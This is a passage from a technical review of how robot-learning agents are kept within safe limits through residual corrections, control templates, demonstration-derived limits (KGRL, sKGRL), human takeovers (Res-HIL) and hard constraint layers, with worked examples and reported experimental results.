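$$\lVert s \rVert \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(2\lVert P\rVert\, C_D + \frac{2}{1+w}\,\lVert PB\rVert\, C_\pi\right)$$

Here C_D is the largest error in the engineer's model of the robot, C_π is the largest difference between the agent's command and the base controller's, and σ measures how robust the base controller is. P and B are matrices from the base controller's design. The theorem assumes that the base controller is a type designed for robustness, that it stabilizes the robot in some region, that the bounds C_D and C_π hold throughout that region, and that the guaranteed range fits inside it.

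A larger weight w shrinks only the agent's contribution to the range. If model errors and the agent each contribute 1 centimetre when w is 0, the range is 2 centimetres. It falls to 1.2 centimetres at w = 4 and 1.1 at w = 9, so beyond a certain point the designer gives up flexibility for almost no extra safety. The guarantee also only keeps the robot near its target, so it doesn't protect a glass that stands within the range.

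In the tests, intermediate weights worked best. For balancing a pole on a simulated cart, Cheng and colleagues designed the base controller with mass and length values that were off by about 60 per cent, and a weight of about 4 gave the best learning. For controlling one car in a line of five, based on real driving data, the best weight was about 5. With lower weights, performance was poor and varied widely between runs. Higher weights made the runs more consistent but reduced performance. Averaging also did better than training the agent with a penalty for deviating from the base controller, although both methods have the same best solution in theory.

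This may be partly because theorems about final performance assume convergence, and Cheng and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning often converges slowly or not at all. When training episodes are few, a policy kept near a mediocre controller can outperform the one an unrestricted agent reaches.

### Tasks that suit a tight template

Padalkar and colleagues consider templates less suited to tasks like juggling and walking. This is a judgement, since they don't report trying a template on any of these tasks.

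In one well-known case, human knowledge held a program back. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch, outperformed AlphaGo, which had started from human games. This lesson applies only partly to robot templates. The human games gave AlphaGo a starting point but didn't limit its moves, whereas a tight template limits what a robot can do. A Go program can also play vast numbers of games without breaking anything, while a robot that needs a person to reset every episode gets too few trials to spend them rediscovering which way a bottle pours.

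Walking offers better evidence, because engineers have tried both tight and loose limits on real robots. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 entirely on hardware. The agent set target angles for its twelve joints 20 times a second. An earlier method kept these angles in a fixed, narrow range around a standing pose, which helped robots learn to walk within 20 minutes but left them slow. Smith and colleagues let the range grow during training. After about 80 minutes, their robot walked 1.4 times as fast as one trained with the earlier method. On harder ground, such as a ramp, a foam mattress and thick grass, it was about twice as fast on average.

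This is the clearest sign in this literature of a performance ceiling on a real robot. The range may not explain the whole difference, because the new method also periodically reset the agent's neural networks, which keeps them able to learn from new data.

Smith and colleagues say that earlier robots that learned in the real world often chose whole leg trajectories, which made it hard to learn much beyond walking or running at different speeds. They describe target joint angles as the common choice for similar robots by 2023. But hand-written gait generators are still used. The five-gait framework and the harmonic policies described earlier, both from 2026, keep a rhythmic structure, though the harmonic policies learn the waveform itself.

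DLR's exclusion of walking therefore seems right for a template that prescribes the path of each foot, but too broad for templates in general. Smith and colleagues' narrow range was also a template, though a simple one. It was based on the fact that small movements around a standing pose rarely make the robot fall, and it did not prescribe a gait. When nobody can write down the right motion for a task, designers can often still limit the size of the agent's actions, and such a limit is easier to widen than a prescribed path.

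### Ways to widen

Methods for widening limits differ mainly in what they change and which signal they use.

| Method | What grows | What decides it | Can it shrink again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed schedule | How often the agent's correction applies | Number of steps so far | No |
| Growing action range | The size of action the agent can choose without penalty | Number of steps, and prediction errors | Yes |
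| Weighting by value error | The agent's share of each command | Errors in predicted reward | Yes |
| Weighting by uncertainty | The agent's share of each command | Spread of several agents' outputs | Yes |

**Timed schedules** are the simplest. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) adds a residual, always between −α and α, to a large frozen policy trained on demonstrations. At each step, the program applies the residual with probability ε and otherwise executes the frozen policy's action alone. Over the first H steps, ε rises steadily from 0 to 1. Without such restrictions, random corrections ruined precise tasks so often that the agent rarely saw a success to learn from. On eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance, the method brought most of the frozen policies close to perfect success. Yuan and colleagues found that a large H was generally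 safe, though a well-tuned H could speed up learning.

"Safe" here means safe for learning, not for the hardware, because a low ε makes corrections rarer but not smaller. In the earlier example, the base controller pulls the tool back at 1 per second while the agent pushes outwards at up to 1 centimetre per second. With ε at 0.1, an agent that always pushes outwards holds the tool an average of 1 millimetre from the target, but if the random draws apply the correction many times in a row, the tool can still approach the full centimetre. If the designer instead increases the maximum speed gradually from zero, the worst case a tenth of the way through is 1 millimetre. On a real arm, it is therefore better to gradually increase the size of the correction than its frequency.

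A schedule also can't react. It keeps widening the limits while the agent fails, the gripper wears out or someone moves the table.

Smith and colleagues' method widens the permitted range of joint angles slightly at every step, but narrows it when the robot behaves unexpectedly. A neural network learns to predict the robot's next state. If a prediction is wrong by more than a set threshold, the program multiplies the range by 0.9 and resumes widening it from there.

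Suppose the range is set to grow from 10 to 50 per cent of each joint's travel over 10,000 steps. Halfway through, at 30 per cent, one surprise cuts it to 27 per cent, and the remaining growth then takes another 10,000 steps. Ten surprises in a row would cut it to about 10 per cent in half a second, at 20 steps a second. The range therefore takes minutes to widen but can narrow almost at once, which is safer than the reverse.

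However, Smith and colleagues enforce the range only with a penalty during training, so the agent can exceed it. They say their main aim was efficient learning, not a formal guarantee of safety. They tried clipping actions to the range and rescaling them to fit it, but neither worked well for their robot. One plausible reason is that when a hard limit moves, the same output from the agent has a different effect. If rescaling makes an output of 1 mean 10 per cent of the joint's travel today and 20 per cent tomorrow, today's records will be inaccurate tomorrow. A penalty changes which actions the agent prefers but not what they do, so the old records stay accurate.

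A control template for an arm still needs a hard limit. The designer can set a fixed outer limit and apply a penalty with a growing range inside it.

**Weighting by value error** is Cheng and colleagues' method for choosing w. The error is the difference between the agent's predicted future reward in one step and the reward it receives plus its prediction for the next step. A large error raises w and gives the base controller more control. In a racing simulator, this method produced the best policy of all the weightings they tried. But a small error only means that the agent predicts its reward well, and an agent that correctly expects to crash also has a small error. At zero error, the formula gives the base controller no weight, so a designer who relies on that controller for protection should set a minimum for w.

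**Weighting by uncertainty** uses the same averaging formula with a different signal. In Bayesian Controller Fusion, Rana and colleagues represent the agent's and the base controller's proposals as bell curves and multiply them. The centre of the result is the weighted average above, with

$$w = \frac{\sigma_{\text{agent}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{base}}^2}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of a proposal. To estimate σ for the agent, the program trains ten agents at once and measures how widely their combined proposals spread. If the base controller's σ is 0.5, control shifts as follows:

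| Agent's σ | Weight w | Agent's share of the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 80% |

The base controller usually outputs one exact action, so the designer has to choose a minimum σ for it, which works like the width of a template. In a simulated navigation task, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. The agent didn't learn with smaller values, because the base controller dominated, or with larger ones, because the base controller had too little influence to guide it. The method adjusts how much control the agent has in each state, but a person still has to set the overall width.

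Rana and colleagues compared in simulation how much agents trained with different methods improved on the base controller. On navigation, their own method improved on it by 116 per cent, an ordinary residual by 95 per cent and Cheng and colleagues' method by 42 per cent. On a task where an arm had to reach a point while keeping a flexible posture, Rana and colleagues' method improved on it by 282 per cent and the residual by 110 per cent, while Cheng and colleagues' method didn't learn. Rana and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, so independent tests would be valuable. The results suggest that pulling an agent strongly towards a poor controller can work less well than letting it make limited corrections to that controller.

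The base controller also took over when the surroundings changed. After 390,000 steps, the researchers moved a trained agent to an unfamiliar simulated arena. The spread of the agents' proposals jumped, which returned control to the base controller, and performance dropped towards that controller's level before recovering. On a real wheeled robot, the trained agent alone collided on both test routes, while the combination completed them in 135 and 117 seconds, about half the time the base controller needed. On a real arm, the combination and the base controller each reached the target in 98.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 78.6 per cent for the agent alone.

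Two weaknesses matter for training on hardware. At the start, all ten networks sometimes produced outputs close to zero, so they seemed to agree before they had learned anything. Rana and colleagues report that the networks diverged after a few updates, but a real arm most needs protection during its first movements. Averaging can also combine two good plans into a bad one. If the base controller steers left around a vase, the agent steers right, and both are equally certain, the average steers straight at the vase. Any averaging method needs a hard limit applied after the average.

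### When to widen and when to retreat

Based on these methods, a reasonable template for a real arm combines a fixed outer limit with an inner limit that the engineer widens in small steps. The rules below are inferences from how the methods work, since none of the studies tested the combination.

Widening the template makes sense when the agent has stopped improving, the same limit keeps changing its commands, and the forces and tracking errors have stayed within their allowances. If the agent is still improving within the current limits, there is little reason to risk widening them. If it has stopped improving but its commands rarely reach a limit, the problem is probably in the reward or the observations, and wider limits won't fix it.

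Frequent corrections alone are weak evidence that the limit is too tight. Because of aliasing, the agent may drift to extreme proposals without any evidence that the region beyond the limit is better. A person can check by steering the robot slowly past the inner limit with a joystick and doing the task there. If that brings no improvement, the engineer should keep the limit where it is.

Operating without failures inside a narrow limit is also weak evidence that a wider limit is safe. DLR ran roughly 325 pouring episodes without a collision, for example, but they are evidence only for the limits in force at the time. Evidence for a wider limit has to come mostly from measurements and deliberate tests in the region it would add.

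Widening the limits is risky because an agent that has learned to propose steps beyond the old ones will immediately move further, without any new learning. The engineer should first check on a computer which of the trained agent's commands would change under the new limits, and then widen them by a few millimetres at a time.

Some templates need an additional input rather than a wider range. For instance, a designer could add a sideways input to let DLR's agent correct its aim while pouring. The easiest way is to include this input from the start with its range fixed at zero, then widen it later to, say, 5 millimetres in each direction. The agent's network then keeps its shape, and the penalty on large inputs discourages extreme values while the input has no effect.

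Widening a limit also makes stored records wrong wherever the old limit cut a command, because the same command would now produce a different action. The program can delete those records or, if it also logged the executed actions, correct them. Yuan and colleagues' method avoids a similar problem. Their value estimate works best when its input is the sum of the frozen policy's action and the residual, and that sum describes what the robot did whether or not the schedule applied the residual.

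After widening a template, the engineer should return to the tighter one at the first sign of danger, such as a jump in prediction error, a growing gap between requested and measured pose, a force above its limit, or contact by an unapproved part. If reward drops but the safety measurements stay normal, the engineer can wait, because the agent has new motions to explore and may do worse for a while.

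Prediction error can also miss some failures. If the mug's stored position is wrong, a thermos may pour steadily onto the table and still behave exactly as the network predicts. An impact raises the error, but only after it has happened. A person watching can react earlier. In *Res-HIL*, which trains residuals on a real arm, the operator takes over when the motion seems likely to cause failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot can't recover from, and hands back control once the robot can recover. The program then penalizes the steps just before the takeover, most heavily the last one. A takeover could also return a template to the last setting that needed no takeovers.

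Narrowing a limit can also cause a jump. If the tool is 5 centimetres from the target and the limit suddenly shrinks to 2, the template commands a 3-centimetre move in a single step. The software should block outward motion immediately but tighten the limit no faster than the arm can safely follow. If the arm has hit something, it should stop first, because the way back may also be blocked.

### Which checks to repeat

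The theorem on perfect filters implies that engineers can reuse a filter for any number of tasks and agents as long as the robot and its surroundings respond to commands in the same way and the same states count as failures. A new reward changes neither condition, but a heavier thermos changes the response, and a glass on the table adds new failure states.

A control template also needs checks when its own limits change:

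| Change | What may no longer hold | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New reward or retrained agent | The agent's habits, but not the limits | A short supervised run |
| Larger permitted region | Clearance for the hand, elbow and upper arm | Inputs at their extremes throughout the new region |
| Higher speed | Stopping distance and tracking | The margin calculation, then the whole test sequence |
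| Additional input | Combined motions and phase changes | All combinations of inputs, and forced phase changes |
| New tool, object or table | Positions, weight and possible failures | The whole test sequence, with new measurements |

Going from three inputs to four roughly triples the testing time. Four inputs that can each be −1, 0 or 1 have 80 combinations besides standing still, compared with 26 for three. If each combination runs for five seconds in each of three phases, the test takes 20 minutes instead of six and a half.

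Engineers can test the outer limit at its full width before training starts, with the highest speed and every input open. Later changes to the inner limit then stay within the tested region, so engineers don't have to repeat most of the tests at every small step. They should still test switching between settings, in both directions and while the arm is moving.

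## Building the template from demonstrations

People who couldn't write a template can often still do the task, and many robot arms let them demonstrate it by guiding the robot's hand. A recording of that motion contains much of what a designer would otherwise have to specify, such as the path, the places that need precision, and the shape of any hinge or rail. It contains much less information about what the robot must never do, because good demonstrators avoid those actions.

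### Learning parts of a Shared Control Template

Drawers and cupboards are the easiest case, because their rails and hinges determine the path. In *Learning and Interactive Design of Shared Control Templates*, Quere, Bustamante Gomez and colleagues (2021) used demonstrations to design templates for both semi-automatically on the EDAN wheelchair. Quere's thesis describes the steps: record the robot's motion, cut the recording into segments, fit a surface or volume from a fixed family to each segment, and assemble the results into phases. The group also proposed two measures of template similarity, and used the finished drawer template to help build the one for a cupboard door. In *Modelling and learning of building blocks for shared control templates*, a master's thesis on the same robot, Bader (2021) used demonstrations to generate template parts for pouring and for opening a drawer.

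The demonstrator has to show enough of the motion to determine its shape. Suppose a door handle is 40 centimetres from the hinge. If the demonstrator opens the door by 10 centimetres, the handle's path bulges 3 millimetres away from a straight line. An error of 1 millimetre in that bulge puts the estimated distance to the hinge anywhere between 31 and 60 centimetres, and a template with the wrong circle would strain the hinge as the door swings further. If the demonstrator opens the door by 50 centimetres, the bulge is almost 9 centimetres and the same error has little effect on the estimate.

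Reaching for a cup is harder to describe with a line or a circle, because no mechanism guides the hand. *A probabilistic approach for learning and adapting shared control skills* instead uses a learned tube for the hand to move through. A person guided the arm through five demonstrations for each of two phases, approaching the cup and lifting it. The software aligned the recordings in time and fitted a model called a Kernelized Movement Primitive, which gives the average position at each moment and how much the demonstrations varied around it. It then built the tube from ellipses centered on the average path, each at right angles to the path and larger where the demonstrations varied more.

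The tube limits only sideways motion. If it also limited motion along the path, it could hold the hand in place wherever the aligned recordings varied little. In the experiment, the template copied the hand's orientation from the nearest point of the average path. A person still designed the two phases, decided that a signal from the user would start the lift, and set the tube's width at five standard deviations.

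That width is generous, because none of five recordings can lie more than about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. If the model reproduced the spread of the recordings exactly, the tube would reach almost three times as far from the average as any demonstration did. Five recordings also give a poor estimate of the spread. Even if human motion followed a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. A person who sees the table can tolerate that uncertainty, but an untrained agent would soon explore parts of the tube that no demonstration had reached.

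A second experiment showed how a learned limit can become unsafe. When the cup stood closer to the middle of the table, the old approach path was so low that the robot's fingers would have hit the tabletop. The tube was still in the right place relative to the cup, but the cup's position relative to the table had changed since the demonstrations. The user corrected the tube without recording new demonstrations. In a correction mode, commands along the path select a point on it, and commands across the path shift the tube there. The same command shifts the tube further where the demonstrations varied more, and the tube's width stays the same.

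These studies suggest the following division of labour, although the last two rows are inferences:

| Part of the template | What demonstrations supply | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The average motion | Which demonstrations are good |
| Width of the permitted region | Where people varied and where they agreed | How far beyond the recordings it may reach |
| Rails and hinges | Position, direction and size | Which shapes to try |
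| Phases | Motion to cut into segments | What triggers each change of phase |
| Forbidden regions | Very little | The limits themselves |
| Force limits | Forces that sufficed for the task | Forces that would cause damage |

### Letting an agent shift the path

If an agent supplies the sideways pushes instead of a user, the same model can guide reinforcement learning. Padalkar and colleagues published this idea in 2025 as Kernelized Guided Reinforcement Learning (KGRL). The agent doesn't have to find the motion from scratch. It starts from the average demonstration and learns where to depart from it. At each time step, KGRL calculates the position to request as a sum of three terms:

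$$\xi = \underbrace{k^{*} A\,\mu}_{\text{average path}} + \underbrace{k^{*} A\,\Sigma\,\bar G\,\alpha}_{\text{push back inside the limits}} + \underbrace{\frac{\beta}{\bar h}\left(\hat k^{*} - k^{*} A \hat K\right)\hat\xi}_{\text{agent's shift}}, \qquad A = (K + \bar h\,\Sigma)^{-1}$$

In the first term, μ lists the average positions from the demonstrations at a series of times. The k and K terms are large for times that are close together and small for times that are far apart, which makes nearby points move together and keeps the path smooth. Σ contains the variances of the demonstrations and the correlations between directions.

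The third term contains the agent's action, ξ̂, and the bracket determines how much of it reaches the robot. Where the demonstrations agree, Σ is small, the two parts of the bracket nearly cancel, and the shift almost disappears. Where the demonstrations vary a lot, A is small and most of the shift remains. The constant β sets the agent's overall influence, and h̄ is β plus another constant, λ, that keeps the fitted path from becoming too extreme.

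A single point in one dimension shows the effect. If λ is negligible and positions are measured from the average path, the third term becomes

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{1 + \beta\sigma^2}\,\hat\xi$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the demonstrations. With an illustrative β of 1 per square centimetre, an agent that asks for a shift of 10 millimetres gets:

| Spread of the demonstrations (σ) | Shift the robot makes |
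|---|---|
| 2 cm | 8 mm |
| 0.5 cm | 2 mm |
| 0.1 cm | 0.1 mm |

KGRL uses the same kind of weighted average that Cheng, Rana and their colleagues used to combine an agent with a base controller. Its weights depend on how much the demonstrations varied. They also apply to exploration noise, so a random action moves the robot a lot in open space and very little where the demonstrations were precise.

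The variance only dampens the agent's actions, however. A large enough action can still push the robot off a precise path, so the designer has to cap the action's size. For regions the robot must never enter, KGRL uses hand-written limits, and the second term enforces them. Each limit has the form

$$g^{\top}\xi \ge c$$

which permits everything on one side of a flat boundary. The matrix Ḡ collects the directions g, and α contains a number for each limit that sets how hard it pushes back. After the agent has chosen its action, the software solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find α. If the shifted path stays within the limits, α is zero and the second term vanishes. If the path would cross a limit, α becomes just large enough to bring it back, and the model bends the neighbouring points along with it.

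Flat boundaries can form a box or a corridor, but they can't describe the outside of a round obstacle. Padalkar lists curved limits as future work, along with limits derived from the range of motion in the demonstrations. The limits apply to the commanded position, so a KGRL template needs the same margins for tracking error as any other template.

Another weakness is that the experiments use time as the model's input, which Quere's templates mostly avoid. The average path keeps advancing even if the robot is stuck, so the requested position could move ahead of a jammed tool unless the agent learns to hold it back or the controller limits the gap.

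### Safe exploration that still got stuck

Padalkar tested KGRL in the simulated room where a filtered residual had often got stuck at a narrow gap. Nine demonstrations showed the way through the gap to the goal. Padalkar then put an obstacle on the average path and made one side of the room off limits, so the agent had to depart from the demonstrations in some places but still follow them closely through the gap.

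Two other agents added ordinary residuals to the same average path, one without protection and one with a hand-written filter that stopped the robot 0.02 units short of the walls and the forbidden zone. All three agents used the same reward and learning algorithm.

| Agent | Hand-written limits | Wall collisions | Entries into the forbidden zone | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain residual | None | Many | Many | Unreliable |
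| Filtered residual | Walls and zone | None | None | Unreliable |
| KGRL | Zone only | None | None | 100% from the start |

The filtered agent explored safely but inefficiently. It tried equally large random shifts everywhere, so at the gap it kept steering at the wall. The filter kept stopping it but didn't help it find the opening. By a rough calculation, if the gap leaves 1 centimetre on each side and the random shifts have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, only 38 per cent of them aim the robot through the opening. If the standard deviation near the gap is 0.4 centimetres, almost 99 per cent do.

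KGRL avoided the walls without the designer having to describe them or write limits for them. The demonstrators had all taken nearly the same line through the gap, so the agent's actions had little effect there. This worked only because the demonstrators' precision reflected a real danger. People can also agree out of habit, such as by always carrying a cup to the left of a lamp, and KGRL would then discourage a good route on the right. If they are careless near something fragile, KGRL would allow too much exploration there. Padalkar acknowledges that demonstrations may suggest a poor exploration strategy and proposes adjusting the variances by hand in such cases.

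An episode counted towards the perfect success rate if the robot reached the goal within 400 steps, and touching the obstacle didn't end the episode. The robot lost at most 4 points for each step within 0.04 units of the obstacle and gained 200 for reaching the goal. The average path already led to the goal, so the KGRL agent could succeed from the first episode while it was still learning to avoid the obstacle. Protecting a fragile obstacle, such as a vase, would also have required a hand-written limit.

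The result is convincing evidence against exploring equally everywhere. It's weaker evidence that the variance of demonstrations is the best guide, since Padalkar didn't test a filtered residual whose noise a designer had reduced near the gap. In another simulation, the KGRL agent received a picture of the room, made up of 47,520 numbers, and learned to avoid the obstacle within 30 episodes. The method therefore doesn't depend on a hand-picked description of the surroundings.

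### Plugging in a connector

For a test on hardware, Padalkar chose a BNC connector, a plug that locks when pushed into place and twisted. The task comes from an assembly benchmark by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A person guided DLR's SARA arm five times through aligning, inserting and locking the plug. The learned motion alone couldn't join the connector, so the agent had to adapt the motion.

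The KGRL agent observed the time, the hand's pose, and the forces and torques on the hand. Four manually written limits kept the hand within 2 millimetres of the alignment position in each horizontal direction. The agent received 60 points for locking the connector and lost 50 if the arm detected a collision from unusual joint torques. It also received small deductions for large actions and for force.

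The agent learned the task in 45 episodes on average, and both the contact forces and the length of the episodes fell as it improved. DLR's agents needed more episodes to learn pouring and clamp insertion, but those tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the KGRL agent started from a motion that nearly worked. The experiment shows that demonstrations can replace much of a hand-written template for a difficult contact task. Nobody ran a plain residual on this connector, so it's unclear how much of the speed came from adapting exploration to the variance of the demonstrations. As with the clamp, the controller didn't enforce a force limit.

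KGRL also makes the arm jump between unrelated paths while the agent explores, because at every step it calculates a new shifted path, executes only the first point and discards the rest. Padalkar's 2026 dissertation adds a smooth variant, sKGRL, which places the robot's last ten measured positions at the start of the path and gives them almost no variance. The model hardly moves points with low variance, so each new path has to pass through the robot's recent positions.

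In ten training runs with each method on the connector, KGRL reached full success after 42 episodes and sKGRL after 44. Padalkar measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, over the first ten episodes and reports that sKGRL reduced it by orders of magnitude.

The smooth agent took longer to learn to avoid the obstacle in the simulated room because it moved through the space more gradually. It still earned a higher total reward, mainly because it lost fewer points for abrupt movement. On the real connector, it earned slightly lower rewards than KGRL because it couldn't react as quickly to high contact forces. Smooth motion protects the arm in free space, but it also slows the arm's retreat from a jammed plug. Padalkar suggests using a shorter history during contact or updating the commands more often.

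### Correcting a neural network trained on demonstrations

KGRL needs only a handful of demonstrations, and a person can inspect the average path and its variance. Larger systems often use behaviour cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from camera images. An agent can then add a residual to the network's output, much as agents in earlier work did with hand-written controllers.

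*Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents ResFiT, a version that freezes the imitation policy and trains a small second network to correct it. Imitation policies often work better when they predict a sequence of actions at once, but on the robot used in the paper such a sequence contained 870 numbers, too many for practical trial-and-error learning. The second network changes only the current action, which has 29 numbers.

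The robot was a wheeled humanoid with two arms and two five-fingered hands. In one task, it had to pick up a small woolly ball and put it in a box. The imitation policy, trained on about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts. After 134 practice episodes, or about 15 minutes of robot motion, the corrected policy succeeded in 64 per cent. In the other task, the robot had to pass a package from one hand to the other and put it in a box. Success rose from 23 to 64 per cent after 343 episodes, or about 76 minutes. The only reward was a single point for success. To compare the policies, the group ran both from the same starting positions without telling the evaluator which was which.

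These are large improvements for a complicated robot, though it still failed in more than a third of attempts. Ankile and colleagues describe the frozen policy as an implicit safety constraint, because agents trained without one learned movements that were faster but more aggressive. They also report that the frozen policy prevents the agent from discovering a fundamentally different strategy. An imitation policy can therefore restrict an agent much as a template does, although nobody has written down where its limits are.

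### Corrections from a person

An agent that has to find useful corrections by chance may take a long time, and some of its attempts will fail badly. *Res-HIL* (September 2026) has a person show it the corrections instead. Whenever the operator takes over, the software subtracts the frozen policy's action from the operator's to work out what the residual should have been:

$$a_{\text{target}} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}}$$

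For example, if the policy moves the plug 4 millimetres forwards and the operator moves it 1 millimetre forwards and 3 millimetres to the left, the target is 3 millimetres backwards and 3 millimetres to the left. Training pushes the agent's corrections towards such targets and towards higher reward. The program deducts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points from the last three steps before a takeover. Success earns 10 points, so these deductions mark when things started to go wrong without outweighing the reward for completing the task.

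The experiments used a UR5 arm and imitation policies trained on 20 demonstrations. The table gives final success rates as percentages. Its third column shows HIL-SERL, which also learns from human takeovers but trains a whole policy instead of correcting a frozen one.

| Task | Imitation, 20 demonstrations | Imitation, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, small variations | 36 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
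| Peg, large variations | 28 | 60 | 94 | 96 |
| Lid for a vent | 44 | 80 | 84 | 100 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 80 | 0 | 88 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 92 | 0 | 100 |

Training took up to 20 minutes for the easier peg task and up to 45 for the others. Results for agents trained online are averages over three training runs, with 50 test positions per run.

The lid task shows that a base policy can preserve the order of steps in the demonstrations. One edge of the lid has to go in before the other, or the parts may be damaged. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening, and would have scored 100 per cent if that had counted as success. Res-HIL, which corrected a frozen base policy, kept to the demonstrated order. This made it slower, at 6 seconds per successful attempt compared with 2 for HIL-SERL, but reduced the risk of damage.

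Human takeovers alone weren't enough. On the easier peg task, the method reached only 20 per cent in 30 minutes without direct training on human corrections, and 92 per cent without the deductions before takeovers. The complete method reached 100 per cent in 8 minutes, or in 16 if the residual didn't start at zero.

The same study tested ResFiT, which ended at 4 per cent on the easier peg task and zero on the other four. This is hard to reconcile with ResFiT's success on the humanoid, although the tasks and robot were different, and a method may do worse when a rival group sets it up. Still, an imitation policy trained on the same 100 demonstrations had scored 84 per cent on that peg task by itself. Even when a good policy is frozen, performance can drop if the agent on top of it learns bad corrections.

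An operator also does not replace a hard limit. If an arm moves at 150 millimetres a second and the operator takes a quarter of a second to react, the arm travels almost 4 centimetres before the takeover begins. That delay may be fine for a cable approaching a cylinder, but it is far too long for a plug already pressing on the rim of a socket.

### Limits around a network that nobody wrote

A hand-written base controller pulls the tool towards a target at a known rate, so a designer can calculate how far a capped residual can push it away. The designer can't do this for an imitation policy, because in a position the demonstrations never covered, the policy may pull the tool back, do nothing, or carry it further off. If each action is a small movement from the current position, capped residuals can also add up. At seven actions a second, a residual of 2 millimetres per action can move the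 tool 7 centimetres in five seconds if the policy doesn't correct it.

Capping the residual therefore limits how much the agent changes the policy's command at each step, but not where the robot can end up. The policy may also be unsafe without any residual. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* reports results for a large pretrained network that learned to put a cube in a container from 245 demonstrations. The network succeeded in 28 of 50 trials. Two of the failures, which happened with no agent exploring, involved an emergency stop or a singularity, a posture in which an arm can't move its hand in some direction and may have to turn its joints very fast.

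The proposal for improving this policy puts a fixed constraint layer after the sum:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \mathcal{S}\left(a_{\text{base}} + B\,a_{\text{agent}}\right)$$

B caps and scales the agent's correction, and S then enforces limits on the total, because limiting only the correction would not catch the network's mistakes. The design has no learning results yet, but it follows from how little anyone can guarantee about the network. It also keeps the useful part of a control template. The demonstrations supply the motion, and a person writes S, which can be a box, a speed limit and a force limit. ResFiT's humanoid had similar protection, with force limits based on wrist sensors and a check to prevent self-collision.

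### Letting a model propose the limits

A person still has to write those limits. Padalkar suggests that vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could infer hard limits for a whole class of objects. They could also adjust a template's settings when people change the scene, or signal when sKGRL should react faster. The dissertation leaves these ideas to future work.

A limit proposed by a model would need at least the checks that a hand-written one does. Replaying good motions isn't enough, because it catches limits that are too tight but not ones that are too loose to have any effect. For example, a model meant to keep a bottle within 14 degrees of upright might write "14" in a file that expects radians. Every demonstration would still pass, because the limit would allow more than two full turns.

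The engineer therefore also needs examples that the limit must reject, such as a bottle leaning at 20 degrees on its way to the mug or a hand 5 millimetres below the tabletop. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* plans a similar check for its automatic judge of success. Successful attempts set the judge's threshold, and separate failures and near misses show how often it accepts a bad result. For limits on motion, a computer can generate most of the bad examples, which avoids damaging equipment to collect them. If a limit rejects all of 30 randomly chosen bad examples, it could still accept almost 10 per cent of similar cases, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

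Even a large set of examples covers only the dangers that someone thought of, and the block-stacking filter described earlier had the same weakness. A model might identify a danger that an engineer missed, so it could be useful for suggesting additional limits. Letting it remove or loosen existing limits is riskier, and an engineer should approve every such change before training starts.
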